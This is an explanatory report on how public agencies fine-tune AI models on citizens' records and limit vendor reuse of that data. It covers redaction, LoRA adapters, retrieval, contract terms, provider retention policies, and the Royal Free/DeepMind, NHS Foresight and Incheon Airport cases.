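# Controlling what vendors do with citizen data when governments adapt AI models

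## How a government adapts a model, and where a vendor meets the data

Many governments now use their detailed records about the people they serve to adapt AI models to public work. An agency starts with a general model built by a company, trains it further on its own files, and uses the result to read letters, sort claims or draft replies. Few agencies do all of this alone. Contractors prepare the files and run the training, cloud companies supply the computers, and any of these firms may handle records that people had to hand over to get a pension or a benefit. Controlling what vendors do with citizen data means setting and enforcing limits on what those firms may do with the records and with anything a model has learned from them.

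In the United States, 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing. These counts cover all kinds of AI, so adapted models are presumably only part of them.

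The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an AI system to sort letters, which it described in a November 2025 transparency record, DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The system processes about 25,000 letters a day, roughly everything that arrives by post and is not a DWP form. It first checks the letters for signs that the writer is in trouble, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic abuse, and lists any that show them for trained staff, who read the original and decide whether to step in. The other letters get one of nine labels, such as "change of address", and go to the right team.

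### From the archive to the training file

The work begins with extraction, when someone copies past letters out of the archive and puts them where developers can use them. Every later stage uses copies. When extracted, a letter contains whatever its writer chose to tell the state, which may include a diagnosis, a debt or a violent partner.

Next, software turns scanned handwriting into text, and the agency or its contractor removes names, addresses and other identifying details. DWP went further for its sorting tool, using redacted letters from its archive to generate synthetic ones, which are invented but resemble real letters. For the vulnerability tool, it started with dummy letters from its own specialist support team. The developers came mainly from the consultancy Accenture, and on this account they could build both tools without seeing an original letter. But DWP did not state who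 redacted the letters, and whoever did so, or checked the software that did, had access to the originals. A redacted letter can also still contain details that help identify the writer, such as a rare illness, an employer and a street.

Labelling attaches to each letter the answer the model should learn to give. DWP has done this on a large scale with no outside supplier, for a separate tool that flags urgent messages from people on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025), support staff had flagged 53,635 messages as urgent by hand. DWP added a random sample of 5,354,268 non-urgent ones, trained the tool on 80% of the total and kept the rest for testing. It acknowledged that some urgent messages may have been labelled non-urgent, because staff had flagged only messages with particular keywords.

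In *AI Appeals Processor*, Vladimir Beskorovainyi (2026) worked with 10,000 Russian-language appeals from citizens to government. Most of his model's remaining mistakes came from overlapping legal definitions of "complaint" and "application". Sorting such letters takes an official's judgement, so a labelled file holds both the citizens' words and the agency's expertise in reading them, and a vendor might want either.

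### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. DWP's message tool is a simple example. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each one its weight, and flags the message if the resulting score passes a threshold. A language model works on the same principle at a far larger scale. BART, the Facebook model that DWP uses for its post, has about 406 million weights, and no single weight stands for a word.

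The base model is the model as its vendor supplies it, before it is trained on any government data. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a chosen set of records. The training software feeds in a labelled letter, compares the model's answer with the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole file. The resulting weights differ from the base model's by amounts that depend on the letters. The model doesn't store any letter as a file, but it may retain some passages well enough for someone to extract them, which is called memorisation. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, warns customers of this in *Encryption of custom models*.

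Developers often leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. The common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one block of the base model is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so that the model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W. This approach can reduce the number of trained weights by two or three orders of magnitude with a small loss of quality, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), and a compressed variant lets developers fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single consumer graphics card.

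An adapter is a file of extra weights that works only with the base model it was made for. It is small enough to copy or take away easily. The adapted model is the base model plus the changes from fine-tuning on government records, whether those changes are stored in an adapter or spread across all the weights.

It is unclear whether DWP's letter tools are adapted models in this sense. DWP describes both as "trained" on synthetic data, but the only adjustments it details are to label wording and confidence thresholds, which don't change a model's weights. An outsider who wants to know what a vendor could have taken from a project has to ask whether the weights were changed or only settings like these.

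### Testing and daily use

Before launch, developers test the model on letters that were not used to train it and count the mistakes. Someone then reads the letters it got wrong, so test data needs as much protection as training data. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which the outside expert Isabel Barbera wrote for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of EU privacy regulators, lists this among the points at which personal data can leak. DWP limited exposure by testing on at least 15 synthetic letters per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. That is little evidence for a system that would handle 25,000 letters a day, so DWP compensated after launch with daily manual checks on live output, which meant learning more from real letters.

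Agencies adapt models to improve accuracy, save time and find urgent cases. On 1,500 test letters, Beskorovainyi measured 82% accuracy for the best model against 67% for individual staff, and average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to about 10. DWP's message tool, which is designed to find rare cases, caught 79.7% of urgent messages in 2024, though only 15.3% of its flags were correct.

In daily use, every new letter passes through the system. DWP redacts each letter before the model analyses it, deletes the text after classification and keeps the platform off the internet. The redaction appears to happen on the platform itself, which Amazon hosts, so unredacted letters still reach Amazon's machines in encrypted form. The system also produces usage data, meaning logs and measurements of how officials use it, but not the text they type and receive.

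The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) uses AI to sort its incoming email, and outside contractors may need to see names and addresses while they fix a fault. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* requires them to have security clearance and to use the department's own devices.

### Looking records up instead

An agency can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the records in a database. When an official asks a question, software searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from those passages.

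Look-up gives an agency much more control over its data than fine-tuning does. When an agency deletes a record from the database, the system immediately loses access to it, whereas AWS advises customers who have fine-tuned on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the data and train a new one. Look-up can also preserve permissions. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes systems that filter out documents the official asking has no right to see. Fine-tuning on files from several departments removes those restrictions, because anyone allowed to question the model may be able to extract what any of the files contained. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes this risk.

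Look-up sends the record to whoever runs the model with each question, and the record may end up in that company's logs or caches, a risk the EDPB also lists. The vendor's contact with the data thus moves from the training stage to daily use. Look-up is better suited to answering an official's question about a rule, which requires the rule's text, than to sorting letters, which is closer to a skill.

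### The parties, and what each can see

Adapting a model involves five kinds of party. The agency holds the records. The main contractor signs the contract and does most of the building. For DWP, this was Accenture, whose staff worked under DWP project managers. The model developer made the base model, the cloud host supplies the computers, and subcontractors do parts of the work, such as transcription or support.

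What a model's developer can see depends on who runs the model. Facebook published BART's weights, so DWP can run its own copy and Facebook sees nothing. Other developers keep their weights closed, and customers send text to a machine that the developer or a partner controls. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and states that customers' prompts and training data are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude models are sold through the same Microsoft platform, but Anthropic runs them on infrastructure it manages itself, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by a customer, David Meyer (2026), in *What customer data is retained by Anthropic when using Claude Models*. An official who switches models within the same catalogue may therefore change which company receives the letters.

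Suppose the benefits agency's contractor works inside the agency's own cloud account. Each outside firm can then see roughly the following.

| Stage | Main contractor | Cloud host | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and cleaning | Full letters if its staff redact them, otherwise redacted text | Encrypted files | Nothing |
| Labelling | Letters and the officials' answers | Encrypted files | Nothing |
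| Fine-tuning | Training file and results | Training file while the job runs, then the new weights | Nothing, unless it runs the training |
| Testing | Test letters and the model's errors | Text going in and out | Nothing, unless it runs the model |
| Daily use | Letters that come up in fault repairs | Text going in and out, and usage data | Usage volume at least, in some services; the text too if it runs the model |

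"Can see" includes data that people could read but normally don't. Microsoft's abuse monitoring may sample a customer's prompts and outputs, which authorised employees can then read unless the customer has approval to turn off human review. A benefits agency's post might well trigger this monitoring, since some letters are about self-harm or violence. The last cell of the table is based on Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, under which Microsoft may give a customer's contact details and usage volume to the model's publisher.

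A subcontractor sees whatever part of the work reaches it. An AI contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the civilian federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause counts as a subcontractor any firm that supplies the contract and handles government data, and that GSA dropped its draft's separate definitions of model developers, operators and integrators. The main contractor's duty to impose its own terms on such firms is called a flow-down. In the entry for third parties' data access terms, DWP wrote only that all of them had suitable clearances, which determine who may look at a letter but not what the firm may do with it afterwards.

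Under European and UK data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instruction. The benefits agency is normally the controller, and its contractor and cloud host are processors. The roles depend on what each party does, so a contractor that starts using claimants' letters to improve its own product becomes a controller for that use, because it has decided for itself why to use them. Barbera's report gives examples of these roles, though it does not state the EDPB's official position, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on personal data in blockchain* points out.

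### Routes of vendor reuse

Vendor reuse is any use of government records, or of lessons drawn from them, beyond performing the contract. It can happen in five ways, and a control that blocks one may not block another.

- Copying records. A contractor keeps an extract on its own systems after the task that called for it has ended.
- Training other models. The vendor feeds the letters, or the officials' labels, into a product for other customers. Microsoft and AWS both state that they do not use customers' fine-tuning data this way, Microsoft adding "without your permission or instruction".
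- Learning from usage data. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, argues that the promise "we don't train on your data" covers much less than most buyers assume. A vendor can keep it and still study which tasks officials abandon or when activity surges, and commercial agreements typically allow this.
- Keeping the adapted model. The fine-tuned model on Microsoft's service is for the customer's exclusive use, but the customer cannot download it. The right to use it and possession of it sit with different parties.
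- Applying general lessons elsewhere. Tillipman's example is a vendor that studies, as the contract requires, where officials give up on a workflow, and comes away with a design principle that contains no government information at all.

The last of these is the hardest to define and is often harmless. Beskorovainyi, who works for the firm Besk Tech, published what he learned from a government deployment, and other agencies can benefit from it.

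### When a control has worked

A control counts as having limited reuse if it made reuse impossible, made the vendor give up a right it would otherwise have had, or exposed reuse and stopped it.

Secure data environments and encryption under the agency's own key both aim at the first. A secure data environment is a computing system, run by or for the public body, where approved people analyse records that they cannot copy out. If an AWS customer withdraws access to its encryption key, Amazon's service can no longer use the adapted model, although copies made earlier and stored elsewhere would be unaffected.

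If a vendor gives up a right, the contract should include a binding term that says so. A statement on the vendor's web page is weaker because the vendor can rewrite it. The change log on Microsoft's data page lists five revisions between June 2023 and October 2025. The buyer also needs a way to act on what comes to light, such as a break clause, which lets it end the contract early at a set date.

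The absence of a reported breach does not show that a vendor hasn't reused citizen data, because reuse inside the vendor's systems leaves the agency's files unchanged and claimants would have no way to notice it. DWP reported that its reviews of the letter tools identified no key risk at any stage, but this does not establish whether Accenture or Amazon could have reused any data. Deleting each letter's text after classification would prevent later reuse of that text, provided someone has checked that the machines actually delete it.

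## Establishing the right to use the records before a vendor sees them

An agency cannot give a vendor a right to use records that the agency itself lacks. If it has no lawful authority to train a model on citizens' letters, the project is unlawful even if the contractor follows every instruction, and no contract clause on reuse can fix that. Before sending a vendor anything, the agency should therefore state a specific purpose, find a legal basis, assess the risks, choose the smallest set of records that will do the job and tell the people concerned. Two projects in the English health service and one at South Korea's main airport went ahead with some of these steps missing or disputed, and each time the public body had to answer for it while its vendors did not.

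### What to settle before any transfer

People write to a benefits agency to get a claim decided. Training a model on their letters is a second use, and the agency has to define it narrowly. A purpose such as "sort incoming post into nine categories" clearly excludes building a fraud detector, whereas "improve services with AI" could cover most kinds of reuse by a vendor.

A legal basis is the rule that permits this purpose, often a statute and sometimes the consent of the people concerned. Sharing English medical records must also comply with the duty of confidence that doctors owe patients, which is separate from data protection law. According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024), a doctor can rely on a patient's implied consent when sharing records for what the NHS calls direct care, meaning with the team that treats the patient. For most other purposes, the doctor should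 ask for consent. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows sharing without consent in specific circumstances.

An impact assessment describes in writing how the project could harm the people in the records and what the agency will do about it. The agency should finish it before transferring the records, while it can still remove or redact fields or keep the work in-house, because after the transfer it can only ask the vendor to return the copies.

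In 1997 the Caldicott Committee, which reviewed how the NHS handled identifiable patient information, told staff to justify their purpose, to use identifiable records only where absolutely necessary, and then to use the minimum. NHS England, which runs the English health service, has an Advisory Group for Data that checks requests for records against these principles. When the group considered a proposed study of deaths among former professional footballers, it suggested that NHS England match the players to its own records and send the researchers only statistics about the matching, so that they could plan the next step without holding any linked records (NHS England, 2025). It also wanted a condition that no data would move until the players had received a leaflet and had a chance to opt out.

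### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On 29 September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals, signed an information-sharing agreement with Google. Google's AI company, DeepMind, was building Streams, a phone app that checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerted the right clinician. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. The alerts did not yet use AI, but DeepMind designed the app so that it could add AI later.

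In October 2015 the trust sent over the records of about 1.6 million people who had attended its hospitals or had blood tests processed in its laboratories during the previous five years. A live feed then ran until 29 September 2017. The data were standard messages that hospital computers generate for events such as an admission, an X-ray order or a test result. The messages identified the patients, and some included clinicians' free-text notes. None of the patients knew of the transfer when it happened, and nobody asked for their consent. The trust did not use section 251 either.

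From the start, as the Court of Appeal describes the contract, Google and DeepMind could use the data for more than direct patient care, including to develop and prove capabilities that would help their commercial prospects. In October 2015 they applied for ethics approval for a separate project, which would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration. They got the approval in November but did not pursue the project. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust signed a five-year memorandum that set out plans for a "wide-ranging collaborative relationship" in research. Within four months, the plans had grown from an app for one condition to a much broader partnership.

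The dataset was also far larger than the testing seems to have needed. DeepMind built the app, Streams, on synthetic data and used real records only to check safety and effectiveness. Google's witness said these tests involved 200 to 300 patients. Lawyers for the patients replied that the UK regulator had described the testing as covering all 1.6 million people in the dataset, and the court did not need to settle the point. On Google's figure, the trust handed over the records of more than 5,000 people for each patient in the tests. Streams monitors every new admission, so once in use it would need records on anyone who might arrive, but it did not go live until February 2017, 16 months after the transfer.

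The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced its findings on 3 July 2017. The trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, patients would not have expected this use of their information, and the trust should have been far more open about it. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists what it asked the trust to promise in a formal undertaking:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and for any future trials;
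- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps on transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them.

Most of this should have been done in the autumn of 2015. An undertaking is a commitment an organisation gives, and the ICO had no statutory power to impose one. It had the power to fine a controller up to £500,000 but did not use it here, and the trust could keep using Streams.

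A firm of solicitors carried out the audit for the trust and reported in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing and operating Streams could count as an aspect of direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed about the testing and told the ICO so. Patients had given implied consent to the testing only if it counted as direct care, in which case the trust needed no other permission. I think most patients would say the Guardian has the better argument, since nobody was treated in the 2015 tests.

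### Why the regulator held the hospital responsible

In DeepMind's reply, published on the day of the findings, Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, wrote that the undertaking treated the trust as the controller of the records and DeepMind as only a "data processor" following its instructions. This determined who was liable, because the 1998 Act placed its duties on the controller and the ICO could fine only the controller. Most of the failures were also ones that only the hospital could fix, because it had the relationship with the patients, owed them a duty of confidence and could have told them how their records were being used.

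The contract weakens the case for treating DeepMind as a processor. A processor acts on instructions, but this agreement entitled DeepMind to use the records for its own commercial development, which makes it look a good deal like a company that decides for itself why to use the data. However, the wider research project never went ahead, and the ICO made no finding that DeepMind had used the records for anything except Streams. The processor label fits what DeepMind did better than it fits what the contract allowed. This result is uncomfortable for agencies, since a vendor could hold a broad right to reuse records at no legal risk while the agency was held responsible for granting it.

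The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1998 Act in May 2018, narrows that gap by putting some duties directly on processors and by treating a processor as a controller if it sets its own purposes. The GDPR would not have helped the Royal Free, whose failures came before DeepMind did anything with the records.

Suleyman and King admitted that DeepMind had made a mistake by not publicising the work in 2015, and that the first agreement "could have been much more detailed" about the project and the rules for handling patient information. The two sides replaced it in 2016 with a fuller contract, which DeepMind published along with its later NHS contracts. Streams eventually passed to Google.

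Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, first sued the companies under the 1998 Act on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He dropped the case after the Supreme Court ruled in another claim against Google that each person must prove financial loss, injury or distress. In 2022 he sued again for misuse of private information. English law lets one person sue for many only if all of them have the same interest, so the claim had to be viable even for the person with the weakest case. The High Court judge considered a patient whose record held only trivial details of a brief visit, and who had already made them public. That patient had no realistic prospect of winning, so in May 2023 the judge threw out the claim for everyone.

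The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). In *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, the barrister Evans (2024) quotes the judges' remark that such a claim will always be "very difficult to bring". The court stressed that it was not deciding whether patients had valid claims against the companies, and both sides accepted that individual claims might succeed if the time limits allowed. But nine years had passed since the transfer, and few people will sue alone over a record they never knew had been transferred.

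### Foresight and the Covid records

The next English project kept its vendors away from the data, but NHS England still paused it. Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, researchers at University College London and King's College London were developing it using Meta's openly available model Llama 2. They trained it in NHS England's secure data environment. Neither the records nor the model could leave that environment without a check.

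NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as de-identified records of about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and the data company Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England says they could not see the data, the model or its outputs. This arrangement gave far stronger protection against vendor reuse than the Royal Free's.

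The dispute was about the purpose for which the records were used. Some came from family doctors (GPs), who are the legal controllers of their patients' files. NHS England had collected these records during the pandemic for Covid-related uses only. In June 2025 the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known the data was being used to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reported that NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

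NHS England defended the Foresight project by telling Digital Health News that a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers covered it, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. According to the campaign group medConfidential, Foresight began only in 2023, so the doctors had looked at an umbrella agreement for Covid research some two years before anyone used it to train this model.

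Each individual project instead needed approval from the consortium's board and from NHS England's representative, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. medConfidential says in its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that more than 100 projects went ahead this way without going to the independent Advisory Group for Data.

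NHS England stopped new projects under the agreement and sent the last eight proposals to the advisory group, which met on 12 June 2025. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that the group supported four and did not support the other four, mostly because Covid was not central enough to them. medConfidential calls this a majority against, but it was half the proposals. For all eight, the group could not tell from the paperwork which datasets the researchers would use. It also asked whether any of the projects involved AI, and advised the controllers to make sure they knew what would happen to a model's outputs after a project ended.

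Foresight's stated purpose left it unclear whether the project was Covid research. NHS England said the aim was to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, and listed uses beyond Covid as a later ambition. But the announcement quoted by medConfidential described predicting heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses, which sounds like general medicine. A purpose that can be read both ways is too vague to tell a GP what will happen to the records.

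NHS England's other assurance was that the data was de-identified. medConfidential argues that this meant replacing names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code and leaving everything else intact. It gives the example of a woman with three children. The dates she gave birth are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find the rest of her medical history. The ICO's guidance treats such data as personal, so using it still required a legal basis. The complaint also says that nobody assessed whether the model had retained personal data.

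Even so, medConfidential accepts that the project could have been done safely under the agreed process. It also understands that the model is still in a locked folder in the secure environment, under NHS England's control. Keeping the model there allowed NHS England to pause the work, but it did not resolve the doubt about whether the project had permission to use the records.

As of late 2026, there is no public sign that Foresight has resumed or that the review has reported. NHS England's project page described it as "currently paused" in July 2025. Two months later, someone who had asked for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model received only part of it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The campaign group medConfidential says in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project's own preprint confirms it has no evidence of success.

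The doctors could force a pause because GPs control the patient records. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), written by a trainee GP, describes a proposal to move that control from clinicians to politicians. If the proposal goes through, the next project of this kind might have no outside controller with the standing to object.

### Travellers' faces at Incheon Airport

Unlike the Royal Free, South Korea's justice ministry could point to a statute. In April 2019 it agreed with the science ministry to develop an AI system by 2022 that would identify and track people at immigration control, according to the press report *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process*. The private companies that were to build it gained access to travellers' photographs from Incheon International Airport and details such as nationality, gender and age. *Insights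 from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) puts the number at more than 170 million individuals. Press reports say 170 million images, which is more likely, since frequent travellers would appear many times.

The public found out in October 2021, when opposition to the project formed around documents that the lawmaker Park Joo-min had obtained. The justice minister said he had learned of the handover that day. Asked whether a developer might use the data commercially, the ministry told Hankyoreh that it still only "plans to restrict the scope of use" in talks with the developer, more than two years into the project (*'I first learned of it today'*, 2021). Rights groups demanded a halt (Biometric Update, *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project*).

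The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, investigated from December 2021 to April 2022 and found the system "generally legitimate". According to Lee and colleagues, the PIPC treated a photograph of a face as ordinary personal information, but the measurements that software extracts from it as sensitive information, which an agency may process only with consent or under another law. The travellers had not consented, but the Immigration Act lets officials collect biometric data at the border and use machines for inspections. The PIPC decided that training an AI system for border control served the same purpose.

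The PIPC then had to decide whether the ministry had *provided* the data to the companies or *entrusted* them with work on it. Korean law separates the two, much as European law separates controllers from processors. Under a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, the answer depends mainly on whether the company has an interest of its own apart from its fee. The PIPC decided that these companies had none, so the ministry had entrusted the data to them, which the law allowed. It noted several minor violations and fined the ministry 1 million won, about $700, for failing to tell the public who the companies were and what they were doing.

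Two objections are strong. Lee and colleagues argue that the more a measure intrudes on people's rights, the more specific its legal authority should be, and a general power to run border checks is a weak legal basis for training algorithms on data from millions of travellers. The second objection is based on the ministry's own words. If it still had to negotiate limits on commercial use in October 2021, it's hard to see how anyone could be sure the companies had no interest beyond their fee. It is unclear what became of the images, or of any models the companies trained on them.

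The law has since moved towards allowing more use of such data, under more supervision. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), parliament passed the change on 20 August 2026. Organisations will be able to develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose, if pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be adequate or if the work is necessary in the public interest. They must disclose this in their privacy policies, carry out a risk assessment for sensitive data and submit to the PIPC's deliberation. The rules take effect six months after promulgation. A ministry in the same position might still avoid them by arguing, as before, that training an AI system falls within the original purpose.

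### What the cases have in common, and how the public reacted

| | Royal Free | Foresight | Incheon Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing or disputed | Legal basis, notice to patients, a completed impact assessment | Whether Covid-only records covered the project, and whether GPs had a say | Public notice of the companies and their work |
| Who answered for it | The hospital trust | NHS England, with no published finding | The justice ministry |
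| Sanction | An undertaking and an audit | None; a pause | A fine of about $700 |
| What changed | A fuller contract, which DeepMind published | No new projects under the agreement | A 2026 law on AI development |

The Royal Free and the Korean ministry both failed to tell people their records were being used, but regulators found a serious breach at the Royal Free and a minor one at the ministry. They differed because the ministry could cite the Immigration Act, while the Royal Free had neither consent nor section 251 approval and had to stretch the meaning of direct care. An official with limited time should settle the legal basis first, but that is not enough, because the ministry won most of the legal argument and still faced a public outcry.

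In 2021 England's health service took people by surprise with a plan to collect GP records for planning and research, and according to medConfidential the plan collapsed within weeks. Patients have two ways to opt out of this sort of use, one through their GP practice and one that applies nationally. The pandemic dataset left out people who had registered the GP opt-out, but NHS England did not apply the national one because of an exception for pandemic purposes. medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for Covid work. If Foresight was not Covid work, the model may have learned from the records of people who had asked the NHS not to use them this way.

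Opt-outs also cause problems for the agency. NHS England justified Foresight partly by arguing that a model has to learn from everyone if it is to work for everyone, including minority groups and people with rare diseases. That becomes harder each time someone opts out because a project took them by surprise.

The timing of notice matters more for a model than for a database, because deleting a record does not undo what a model has already learned from it. Someone who read about Foresight in June 2025 and opted out that day would not have changed the model that already existed.

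## Choosing where the training runs

Where an agency trains a model affects how far it must rely on a vendor's word about what happens to its records. If the agency trains on its own machines and never gives the contractor an extract, the contractor has no copy to keep. If a cloud company runs the training on its machines, it could keep a copy, and the agency would have to rely on the company's promise and whatever logs the agency can see.

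Agencies have four main options for where to train a model. They can upload the training file to a model developer's own fine-tuning service. They can use a cloud company's service inside their own account, where they decide who gets access and can hold the encryption key. They can bring the vendor's people and software into a secure data environment, or train on government hardware with no internet connection.

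| | Vendor's own service | Cloud account the agency controls | Secure data environment | Isolated government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the records | The vendor's systems, and sometimes its staff | The cloud company's systems, and contractors the agency admits | Approved people, on screen only | Agency staff, and any vendor staff on site |
| What the agency can log | Little beyond its own activity | Logins, and each use of its own key | Sessions, jobs and every file that leaves | Whatever it sets up itself |
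| Who can copy the weights | The vendor | The cloud company for closed models, the agency for open ones | Nobody, without a check | Anyone who can attach storage |
| Cost | Few staff, but a shrinking choice of models | Cloud engineers, and often older models | Slow approvals, trained checkers, limited computing power | The most staff, and only models the agency can install |
| Reuse it blocks | None, only promises | Copying by the contractor, if the agency sets permissions well | Copying records, training other models, keeping the adapted model | The same, and the host's usage data |

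None of the four options stops a vendor's staff from applying general lessons elsewhere. The choice also has effects long after the training run. If a vendor holds the adapted model and will not release it, the agency has to send that vendor every new letter for as long as it uses the model.

### The vendor's own service

OpenAI does not train its models on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. It keeps fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them. Under its strictest privacy setting, zero data retention, it stores no customer text after answering a request, but this setting is not available for fine-tuning. In August 2026 the company previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while showing its staff only the type and severity of an alert (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). That system does not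 cover fine-tuning either, so the training file, probably the most sensitive thing an agency uploads, gets the weakest protection.

Outside the United States, data location is another problem. OpenAI can store a British customer's text in the UK, but it may process the text abroad and send usage data anywhere.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the platform has accepted no new customers since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. They can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. After the January cutoff, a customer who finds that a tuned model has memorised someone's letter could delete the model but could not train a clean replacement on the platform.

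### A vendor service inside the agency's cloud account

When training runs in the agency's own cloud account, the agency keeps the training file in storage it controls, and the contractor's staff use logins that the agency issues and can cancel. Microsoft stores training data in the customer's own part of its cloud, in the same geography, and lets the customer delete it at any time. AWS says it keeps no training data after a fine-tuning job ends.

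Holding the encryption key lets a customer track the key's use as well as control access. An AWS customer that supplies its own key can log every request Amazon's service makes to use it, but the customer cannot see or audit the use of Amazon's default key. An older Google Cloud white paper said that Google's staff needed a business reason to enter the area that held a customer's adapter, and that the customer got a record of each visit.

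The agency can undo much of this with one setting. Microsoft sells a cheaper option, Global Training, and told customers when it launched that training data and the resulting weights may be copied to another region. An official who chooses the lowest price could send an adapted model abroad without meaning to.

Whether the agency can move the tuned weights off the vendor's cloud depends mainly on the base model. A tuned closed model stays with the cloud company. With an open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, Google writes the tuned weights to the customer's own storage, and the customer can run them elsewhere, according to Google Cloud's *Tune an open model*. The agency then doesn't depend on the vendor to run the model, but a contractor with the wrong permissions could copy the weights.

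Using a closed model also limits capability, because the newest ones often can't be fine-tuned. In May 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as the OpenAI models open to fine-tuning. By then OpenAI had announced that it would retire o4-mini from its own service in October. An agency that wants a current model will often have to put instructions or looked-up records in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

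### What the providers keep from daily use

The providers' retention rules matter most after launch, when real letters arrive every day. These were the main terms in late 2026, according to documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*) and Google Cloud.

| Service and model | What the company keeps by default | Who may read it | How an agency can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
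| OpenAI, direct | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | OpenAI's software, and staff in some cases | Apply for zero data retention |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | A sample of text that software flags | Authorised Microsoft staff | Apply to switch storage off |
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No action needed |
| AWS, closed OpenAI models | Flagged text, up to 30 days | Software | Ask for zero retention |
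| AWS, Claude Fable models | Everything, up to 30 days | Software, and AWS staff for flagged text | Choose another model or seek an exemption |
| Google, most of its own models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Buy under a negotiated Master Agreement |
| Google, Claude Fable and newer GPT models | Everything, up to 30 days | Software run by Google and the developer, and Google staff for flagged text | Seek an exemption, which the developer must approve |

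Which companies receive citizen data can depend on the cloud a government uses and when it uses it, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data retention of at least 30 days for the company's most capable models on every cloud, with limited exceptions. At launch, AWS customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now does any review itself and doesn't pass the text on. Google's customers still had to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic in November.

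An agency can protect itself against such changes with a technical rule. AWS's *Data retention* describes how an administrator can block every retention setting except zero across the organisation. A model that requires retention then will not run, so an official cannot switch to it by accident. The retention setting applies separately in each region, so the administrator has to cover them all. On Microsoft's service, an agency with approval to switch off storage can check that the "ContentLogging" property is "false", although software may still scan the text as it passes through.

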